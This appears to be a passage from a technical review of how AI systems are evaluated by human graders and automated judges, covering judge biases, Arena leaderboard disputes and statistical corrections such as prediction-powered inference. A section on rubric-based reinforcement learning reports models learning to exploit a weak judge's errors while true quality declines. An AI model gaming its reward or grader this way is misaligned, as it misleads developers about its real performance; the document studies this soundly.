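The human graders in these datasets had to choose one answer, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The experiments show how badly the usual validation can go wrong, but not how often it does.

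Clearer instructions remove some of this disagreement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked sentences for factual accuracy had to count an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. Without this rule, careful raters could have disagreed about every opinion in the sample. Where no such rule is possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. For evaluators who already have forced choices, collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items worked almost as well in their experiments.

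When graders hold different views about how an AI system should behave, a rule that settles the question adopts one of those views. If half of the graders think a chatbot should discuss medication doses with a teenager and half think it should not, an instruction to fail all such answers will produce excellent agreement, but it will also hide that many people disagree with the standard. Taking a majority vote also adopts one view and hides the disagreement, though less openly.

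### What public votes measure

Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, gives its graders almost no instructions. It converts their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two models' strengths determines how often one beats the other. Leaving ties aside, the formula on Arena's scale is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

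A lead of 100 points means the stronger model wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

A vote shows which answer a visitor preferred to a question they chose. With enough votes, this is good evidence of what Arena's users like, on prompts that change from day to day. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because visitors don't have to check the answers and often couldn't. Surge AI, which sells human data labelling, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer made up a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has an interest in making free public votes look bad, and its own graders can be wrong too. But its example fits what Hosking and colleagues found with paid crowdworkers.

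Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on Arena's leaderboard, but the version ranked there was not the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules made such problems worse. Using data on 2 million votes and 243 models, they found that some developers tested many private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. This inflates scores even if the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the developer can keep the highest. The researchers, several of whom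 worked for the AI developer Cohere, demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and says any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. It also rejects the paper's simulation of how much a developer can gain, because the researchers chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. (The paper's text gives two different results, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20.) LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

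Both sides are right about luck, because identical models should have overlapping intervals, but a developer can still exploit the noise. With margins of error like those in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high. New votes would then gradually correct the error.

If a variant wins because it suits voters' tastes, new votes will not correct its score, since the new voters have similar tastes. LMArena regards this as a benefit because testing helps developers find their best models, which is true if "best" means most popular. If a developer picks the variant with the most confident tone, its lead will be real and lasting, but its answers may be no more accurate. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the selective publication of scores, which he thought encouraged developers to game the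 system.

The two sides also disagree about the value of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an automated judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. The objection is fair, but the result does show that a developer can greatly raise a model's win rate with one judge by training on similar prompts.

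Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results in private. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Arena has also begun to measure some things without votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 describes a score for AI agents based on how often their command-line calls fail.

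### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict first

To save time, an evaluator may show reviewers the automated judge's verdict and ask them to correct any errors. But people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes the result as a rubber-stamp effect, in which reviewers under time pressure accept the judge's verdict even when it is wrong.

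Graders with less expertise in a topic seem more likely to defer to a model's verdict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who had graded AI-written research reports could keep their grade, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Experts whose background only loosely matched the topic switched significantly more often than specialists, who more often called the difference subjective. Switching may be sensible for someone who knows less, but an evaluator who wants to check the model's grading needs the grades people gave before they saw its verdict. This study had them because the experts committed to their grades first.

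Anchoring makes a judge look more accurate and less biased. Suppose a judge passes 60% of a system's answers, while experts working alone would pass 50%. Of all the answers, 20% are passed by the judge but would be failed by the experts, and 10% are failed by the judge but would be passed by the experts. They therefore agree 70% of the time, and the judge's bias is 10 points. If the experts instead see the judge's verdicts first and adopt them in half of each type of disagreement, agreement rises to 85%, the experts' pass rate rises to 55%, and the bias appears to be 5 points. Anyone who used these human grades to correct the judge's score would remove only half of the error.

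Hiding the verdict prevents this, but Dietz notes that experts who grade long answers without help get tired, miss details and change their standards as they work. Most ways to support graders without showing them a verdict have them write down what matters before any model is involved.

### Whether a judge is as good as another person

An automated judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may seem good enough to replace one of them. A related argument is that human agreement sets a ceiling for automated judges. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap.

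Whether 71.4% is a ceiling depends on why the experts disagreed, which the agreement rate alone can't show. Suppose that 57% of the pairs were toss-ups, on which experts split evenly, and that everyone agreed on the rest. Two experts would then agree 71.4% of the time, and no judge could agree with them more often. Suppose instead that every pair had a right answer and each expert independently missed it 17% of the time. Two experts would again agree about 71% of the time, but a perfect judge would agree with each expert 83% of the time. A judge that agreed with the experts only as often as they agreed with each other would be wrong on 17% of the pairs.

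Even a judge that makes as many mistakes as a person may be a poor substitute if its mistakes all go in one direction. Suppose half of a system's answers are good, and each human grader gets 15% of verdicts wrong, equally often on good and bad answers. Two people then agree on 74.5% of answers (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). An automated judge also gets 15% wrong, but only by passing bad answers. It passes every good answer and 30% of the bad ones. If its errors are unrelated to the human ones, it agrees with a person on 85% of the good answers and 64% of the bad ones, which also averages 74.5%. By the usual test, the judge is exactly as good as another person, but it gives a very different score:

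| Answers graded | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% ± 10 | 65% ± 9 |
| 1,000 | 50% ± 3 | 65% ± 3 |
| 10,000 | 50% ± 1 | 65% ± 1 |

People wrongly pass as many answers as they wrongly fail, so their mistakes cancel out. The judge's mistakes produce a bias of 15 points, which does not shrink as it grades more answers.

The human mistakes cancel completely only because half of the answers are good. If 80% were good, the same graders would pass only 71%, because they would wrongly fail more answers than they wrongly passed. Taking the majority verdict of three graders on each answer would raise the pass rate to about 76%, and more graders would bring it closer to 80%.

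Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that automated judges can give the same text different grades on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces that variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Human graders lose much of this advantage when they share a bias, such as the crowdworkers' trust in assertive texts. Averaging their grades then precisely measures how convincing the answers are, which may differ greatly from how accurate they are. Human grading is therefore easiest to justify when the graders know the subject and work independently.

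An automated judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may be a reasonable replacement for a single human grader when an evaluator needs a verdict on one answer. An evaluator who needs a system's overall score should also compare the judge's average with the human average on the same answers. In the example above, grading 100 answers both ways would probably be enough to reveal the problem, because the two averages would differ by about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

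## Experiments that isolate the errors of automated judges

An automated judge might score a system 15 points higher than people do because the system's answers are unusually long or confident, or because the judge is the model that wrote them. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers run controlled experiments. They keep the substance of an answer fixed, change one feature that should not matter, and count how often the verdict changes.

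### How the experiments work

The simplest experiment swaps the order of two answers. Suppose one answer correctly calls 0.9 larger than 0.11 and the other calls 0.11 larger. Researchers show the judge the correct answer first, and it chooses that answer. They then reverse the order. If the judge now chooses the wrong answer, it has picked the first answer both times.

Chance could also explain the change, because a judge may give a different verdict on an identical prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred between the two identical runs. If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts after a swap and 10 of 100 on a repeat, they attribute 16 to the swap. This slightly understates the effect, since chance sometimes reverses a verdict that the swap had changed.

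The better answer must also remain better after the alteration, because otherwise the judge would be right to change its verdict. A wrong verdict does not always show bias. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36. This mistake shows a lack of knowledge or attention, but it shows bias only if something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, caused it.

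### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, released in March 2026, to test 12 biases in the same way. Seven concern the style of an answer: its length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery of the user, emotional tone, and concrete details such as numbers. Two concern text around the answers: a claim that most people prefer one of them, and a phrase that makes the second look like a correction of the first. The other three concern the order of the answers, statements of the writer's gender, and statements of the writer's race.

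The researchers started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For the style biases, a language model rewrote both answers, removing the feature being tested from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. This left 4,504 cases across the 12 biases. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong, so lower is better.

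| Judge | Position | Length | Confident tone | Cited authority | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8% | 66.0% | 35.3% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 41.2% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 30.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 10.2% |

Of the 18 judges tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest share of its correct verdicts overturned overall. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specifically to grade, had the largest share, at 42.4%, and a confident tone overturned 68.4% of its correct verdicts. High accuracy on unaltered answers did not guarantee resistance to such changes either. Two reward models (models that output a score instead of text) were both about 83% accurate on those answers, but one lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other 11.4%.

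The benchmark doesn't subtract changes that would have happened by chance, which matters most for the best judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The relative difference between the two judges is therefore larger than in the headline figures of 10.2% and 35.2%.

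### Judges of late 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested five newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They also ran two judges from 2024 on the same prompts. The figures show how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond the number expected by chance.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
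|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padded the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padded the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Gave an answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Added an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Added an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claimed that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

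Position bias has almost disappeared from these judges, and what remains mostly affects verdicts that were unreliable anyway. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. A judge's original choice was right 60% to 69% of the time when it kept its verdict after the answers were swapped, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, when it changed its verdict. Grading every pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did on MT-Bench, identifies these cases but requires twice as many judgments.

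Length bias has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rewarded padding; the judges of 2026 penalize it. An experiment that pads only the worse answer would not detect this, because a judge that penalizes padding would still pick the better answer. Whether this penalty is an error is debatable, because the added sentences only repeated what the answer had already covered, and many readers would prefer the shorter version.

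In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, yet marked down obvious filler. The leading judges they tested showed little of this bias toward elaboration.

Emotional tone affects the new judges as much as the old ones. But Lukassen and colleagues made the tone obvious when they rewrote the answers. One angry answer to an arithmetic question about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a person might well mark that down too. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. They did not test confident tone, so the best figures for it are still those from JudgeBiasBench, which tested older models.

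The results on citations conflict. The newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment seem to mark answers down for a citation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found the opposite when they added source titles and retrieved snippets, like those search-based systems display, to one answer in each pair. The two answers had the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with sources 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length could not explain this, because naming a source had a stronger effect than adding text.

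The judges may be reacting to how believable a citation looks. Lukassen and colleagues used invented and sometimes absurd citations, including one that attributes a remark about birds leaving the nest to Nelson Mandela. It is reasonable to mark down an answer for citing a fake source, and to reward it for citing a real one if readers need to check the answer. Neither experiment compared real citations with fake ones, so this explanation remains a guess.

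### Self-preference

Self-preference is harder to isolate, because a model may rate its own answer highly simply because the answer is good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solved this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

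self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

Revealing who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so the models weren't simply favoring answers labeled with their own names. More likely, the same beliefs shape a model's answers and its grades. A model that treats one drug as the best treatment will recommend it when answering and rate it highly when grading. The experiment can't show whose ranking was more accurate because it compared each model with other models, not with physicians.

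Using several judges reduces the advantage a model gets from grading itself. If only one of the eight models did the grading, that model would gain the full advantage. If all eight graded and the evaluator averaged their rankings, each model's own vote would improve its average rank by only about 0.15 places, and every competitor would have a similar advantage.

Other research suggests that some apparent self-preference has another cause. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge often misgrades answers to questions that are too hard for it, whoever wrote them. A fair test therefore measures whether the judge favours its own wrong answer more than a similar wrong answer from an equally capable model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of written text, which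 removed differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were grading. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

In ordinary evaluations, researchers have often found little or no preference for a judge's own model family:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
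- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference, and its comparisons between models stayed much the same whichever judge did the grading.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no detectable preference in any of three families.

The last result is the most informative because human scores account for real differences in quality. But it covers only three families on one set of questions, and Ansari and colleagues found a much larger effect, so evaluators shouldn't assume that self-preference is absent.

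### When removing a bias makes grades worse

An evaluator who knows about a bias can subtract it statistically or tell the judge to ignore the feature that causes it. Either remedy can make the grades less accurate if the feature is also a sign of quality.

Xu and colleagues studied the statistical remedy. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into scores, with a term for length:

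log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + position effect

Here c is the reward that the judge gives for length. If long answers keep winning, the comparisons cannot show whether the judge is rewarding length or the long answers are better. Raising the formula's quality value for every answer in proportion to its length, and lowering c to match, would leave the predicted verdicts unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real judges. Even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. Position doesn't have this problem, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

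The correction therefore assumes that length and quality are unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for LLMBar, a test set in which some pairs are designed to make the worse answer look attractive. A correction fitted to the known right answers raised agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one group of these pairs. The assumption is wrong for SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, because people also preferred longer summaries. The correction removed real differences in quality along with the bias, and the share of the best summaries that the method identified fell from 52% to 43%. That test covered only 20 articles, but the correction also caused a smaller loss on a second dataset in which longer answers were better.

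An evaluator can test whether a correction is justified in two ways. The first is to write the same content in a short and a long version, so that any difference in the judge's verdict must come from length. The second is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never let through a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per label count. But with 40 labels, it let through only 59% of the corrections in cases where length was misleading.

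Telling a judge to ignore a feature can also stop it from preferring the better answer. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers in which both reached the right conclusion. In each pair, the answer without citations explained the conclusion fully, while the one with citations left out a step. Two people independently preferred the fuller explanation in 91 pairs. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the fuller explanation every time. When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first, Claude did so only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, Claude's figure fell to 11% and GPT-5.5's to 2%.

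A simple check would have missed this loss, because the strict prompts stopped judges from rewarding citations on answers with equal content, and the judges still recognised at least 93% of clearly wrong answers. The judges failed to detect only the moderate differences, which developers often need to see when comparing two good systems.

Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all of these verdicts by splitting the task. A first call to the model removed the citations and recorded what each answer concluded, supported and left out, and a second call compared the records. This method cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call also did part of the grading, because it identified missing steps.

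Training a judge to resist biases seems to reduce its accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on examples in which a worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature. Its score on JudgeBiasBench improved from 26.9% to 10.8%. Its accuracy on four general tests of judges was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than after the same training without these examples. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead reported a gain, with the full training programme raising a model's agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. The final figure was about a point lower without the stage aimed at bias.

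### When a judge's score becomes the target

A judge's errors matter more once developers use its scores to choose or train systems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A developer who picks the system with the highest score selects for all three. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot vary as much in a feature the judge wrongly rewards as they do in quality, and the two are unrelated. If we ignore noise, about half of the winner's lead in score over the average version would come from better quality.

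Training can amplify this effect, because it can produce answers with more of the rewarded feature than any earlier version had. Even nearly empty answers have received high automated scores. In the classic experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a reward model and measured the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for the true goal. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising beyond a certain point lowered the gold score.

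Developers now often train models against rubrics, whose specific criteria might make them harder to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model to earn high rubric scores from one judge and measured its progress with a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak model, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off.

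Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The judge wrongly accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a required claim, or gave a related idea in place of the required one. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow.

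*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found an even clearer decline. On a set of research questions, a stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. A training judge that overscored every answer equally would not cause such a fall, so the model must have been learning to exploit the judge's errors at the expense of quality. The paper proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice.

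A better judge does not help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained by the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained version's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was assigned to whether answers included something, and less than 9% to whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent.

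The panel consisted of language models, so this experiment doesn't show directly what people would have preferred. Language models used as judges in 2026 tend to mark down padding, which may have exaggerated the panel's preference for the original model's shorter answers. But the panel members agreed with expert graders on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, and the loss of factual accuracy would matter to any reader.

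### How large the errors are in ordinary use

Controlled experiments show that a feature can change a judge's verdict, but they do not show how much it distorts the results of a normal evaluation. The distortion depends on how often the feature occurs in each system's answers. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to any answer with source labels. If 80% of one system's answers and 70% of another's have them, the first system gains an unfair advantage of 1 point in its average score. If the second system never uses source labels, the advantage is 8 points.

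A judge's verdicts on single answers can also vary between runs without changing the overall result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges changed some verdicts whenever they repeated a comparison of two models, but the same model won all ten runs in both orders. One of the models was clearly stronger, so a closer contest might have ended differently.

A single judge's measured bias varies with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second, while Xu and colleagues found almost no position bias in the same model when it compared factual answers. The measured bias also depends on how researchers record verdicts. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which judges did not begin their response with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts when the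 researchers forced an immediate choice, and 47.5% when they let the judges finish writing.

An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a bias figure from a published experiment. Comparing the judge with human graders on a sample of the same outputs measures the combined effect of all its biases, including those no one has thought to test for.

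## Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

After people re-grade a sample of the outputs a judge scored, the developer can use their grades to correct the judge's average. The correction is still worth making when the agreement rate on that sample is high.

### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

When all of a judge's mistakes go in the same direction, its bias equals its disagreement rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can therefore have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, as long as the system gives enough bad answers for the judge to wrongly pass or enough good ones for it to wrongly fail.

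Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers from each of two systems. System A gives good answers 70% of the time, and the judge's only mistakes are good answers marked bad, so A scores 60%. System B gives good answers 55% of the time, and the judge's only mistakes are bad answers marked good, so B scores 65%. The judge's scores put B ahead by 5 points, although A is better by 15.

An agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only for systems more than 2(1 − r) apart. That is 20 points at 90% agreement and 30 points at 85%, the agreement rate from MT-Bench. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two systems 2 points apart, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

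These are worst cases, and a judge with much lower agreement can still rank systems correctly if its mistakes are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and used a random wrong answer for the rest. The models' ranking hardly changed, because the errors affected all of them in the same way.

Real judges don't make random mistakes, and a judge weaker than the systems it grades can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each system's answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Systems A and B both get those 80 questions right. Of the other 20, A gets 15 right and B gets 5. The judge is wrong on all 20, so it gives credit only for wrong answers. It therefore gives A a score of 85 and B a score of 95, although A answered 95 questions correctly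 and B answered 85.

| | Correct answers | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 80 + 5 = 85 |
| System B | 85 | 80 + 15 = 95 |

If a judge marks systems against its own answers, the questions have only two possible answers, and each system is right wherever the judge is right, then a system's score equals the judge's accuracy plus the system's error rate, so every improvement lowers the score. With four answer options and real models, the effect is weaker but still serious. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to mark the ten leading models of mid-2024, the ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse. The problem should be smaller when the judge has a reference answer or when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

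### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a human sample to estimate the judge's bias and then subtracts it. The judge grades a large set of outputs. It also grades a smaller set drawn at random from the same source, and people grade that smaller set too. The estimate is

average automated grade on the large set + average of (human grade − automated grade) on the human sample

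where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the developer repeated the procedure with new random samples. On average, the first term equals the judge's pass rate and the second equals the true pass rate minus the judge's pass rate, so their sum equals the true pass rate. This works however bad the judge is, and the developer doesn't need to know why the judge makes mistakes.

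Suppose a judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. On 200 further answers from the same system, the grades are:

| | Person: pass | Person: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 126 | 26 | 152 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The person passed 66% of the sample and the judge passed 76%, so the judge's bias is about 10 points. PPI subtracts this from 78% and gives 68%.

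How precise is this estimate? With N answers in the large set and n in the human sample,

variance = Var(automated grade) / N + Var(human grade − automated grade) / n

The first part is tiny here because N is 10,000. For the second part, the grades differ on 32 of the 200 answers, or 16%, and the variance of the difference is 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.15. The standard error is the square root of the total variance, or 2.8 points, and a 95% margin of error is about twice that. The human grades alone give an estimate of 66% with a standard error of 3.4 points, because their variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22 instead of 0.15.

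Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human-graded answers. If the judge graded a million answers instead of 10,000, the standard error would fall only from 2.77 to 2.74 points.

### How much weight to give the judge

Plain PPI can also be less precise than human grades alone. Suppose 95% of a system's answers are good, and the judge wrongly fails 8% of all answers and wrongly passes 2%, so it agrees with the human grades on 90%. Human grades vary little because nearly every answer passes, but the differences between human and automated grades vary more. With 200 human grades, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points without the judge and 2.2 with it.

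A refined version of the method, PPI++, solves this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (automated average on the large set − automated average on the human sample)

The estimate uses only the human grades when λ is 0 and is plain PPI when λ is 1. In the worked example, the judge passed 78% of the large set but 76% of the human sample, which suggests that the people happened to get a slightly worse batch of answers. Plain PPI adds the full 2 points to the human average of 66%, and a smaller λ adds less. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the two automated averages have the same expected value and the term in brackets is therefore zero on average.

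The value of λ that gives the smallest variance is

λ = Cov(human grade, automated grade) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(automated grade)]

For pass-or-fail grades, the covariance divided by the variance equals the human pass rate among answers the judge passed minus the human pass rate among answers the judge failed. In the example, these rates are 82.9% (126 of 152) and 12.5% (6 of 48), a difference of 0.70. Dividing by 1 + 200/10,000 gives a λ of about 0.69. The estimate is then 66 + 0.69 × 2 = 67.4%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The developer would need about 330 human grades instead of 200 to get the same precision from human grades alone.

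With this λ, the variance is

Var(human grade) / n − Cov² / [n × (1 + n/N) × Var(automated grade)]

The first part is the variance of the human average alone, and the second part can't be negative. So if the developer knows the best λ, adding the judge never makes the estimate less precise. For the system with 95% good answers, the best λ is about 0.25, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points, slightly below the figure for human grades alone.

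Sometimes the best λ is zero. A judge that passed 95% of this system's answers at random would agree with people 90.5% of the time and have no bias. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were good, so they couldn't make the estimate more precise.

In *AutoEval Done Right* (2025), Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on five image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. They used each classifier's confidence in its own answer as the automated grade. This shows that PPI can work without a separate judge, using probabilities from the system under evaluation. Both plain and weighted PPI gave estimates about as precise as those from 50% more human labels alone. Weighted PPI also ranked the classifiers more accurately than plain PPI or the human labels alone.

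### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

An older method uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to automated judges. It rearranges the earlier formula for a judge's expected pass rate to give the true rate:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

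In the worked example, the judge passed 126 of the 132 good answers, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and failed 42 of the 68 bad ones, a specificity of 61.8%. The estimate is (0.780 + 0.618 − 1) / (0.955 + 0.618 − 1), or about 69.5%.

The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the numerator. Here J is 0.57, so dividing by it multiplies those errors by about 1.75.

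Rogan and Gladen's correction looks quite different from PPI, but when both use the same human sample, it is the weighted formula with λ set to 1/J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives this connection. All the estimates in the example therefore differ only in how they treat the 2-point gap between the judge's two pass rates:

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
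| Human grades alone | 0 | 66.0% | 3.4 points |
| Weighted PPI | 0.69 | 67.4% | 2.6 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 68.0% | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.75 | 69.5% | 3.9 points |
| Judge alone, uncorrected | – | 78.0% | 0.4 points |

The corrected estimates are all within 4 points of each other. The uncorrected score is far above them, even though its standard error is tiny. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than an estimate from the human labels alone.

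Lee and colleagues worked out when their corrected estimate has a lower variance than the same number of human grades used alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85%, even when half of the system's answers are good, which is the case where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

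Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six early chatbots, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the human sample. The correction removed the bias, bringing the average error close to zero for all six. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Which method is most precise

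*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order in the example holds whenever people grade a random sample of the same outputs and the samples are large. Weighted PPI then has a lower variance than plain PPI, which has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. For pass-or-fail grades, no other method that stays unbiased in large samples has a lower variance than weighted PPI, although some equal it.

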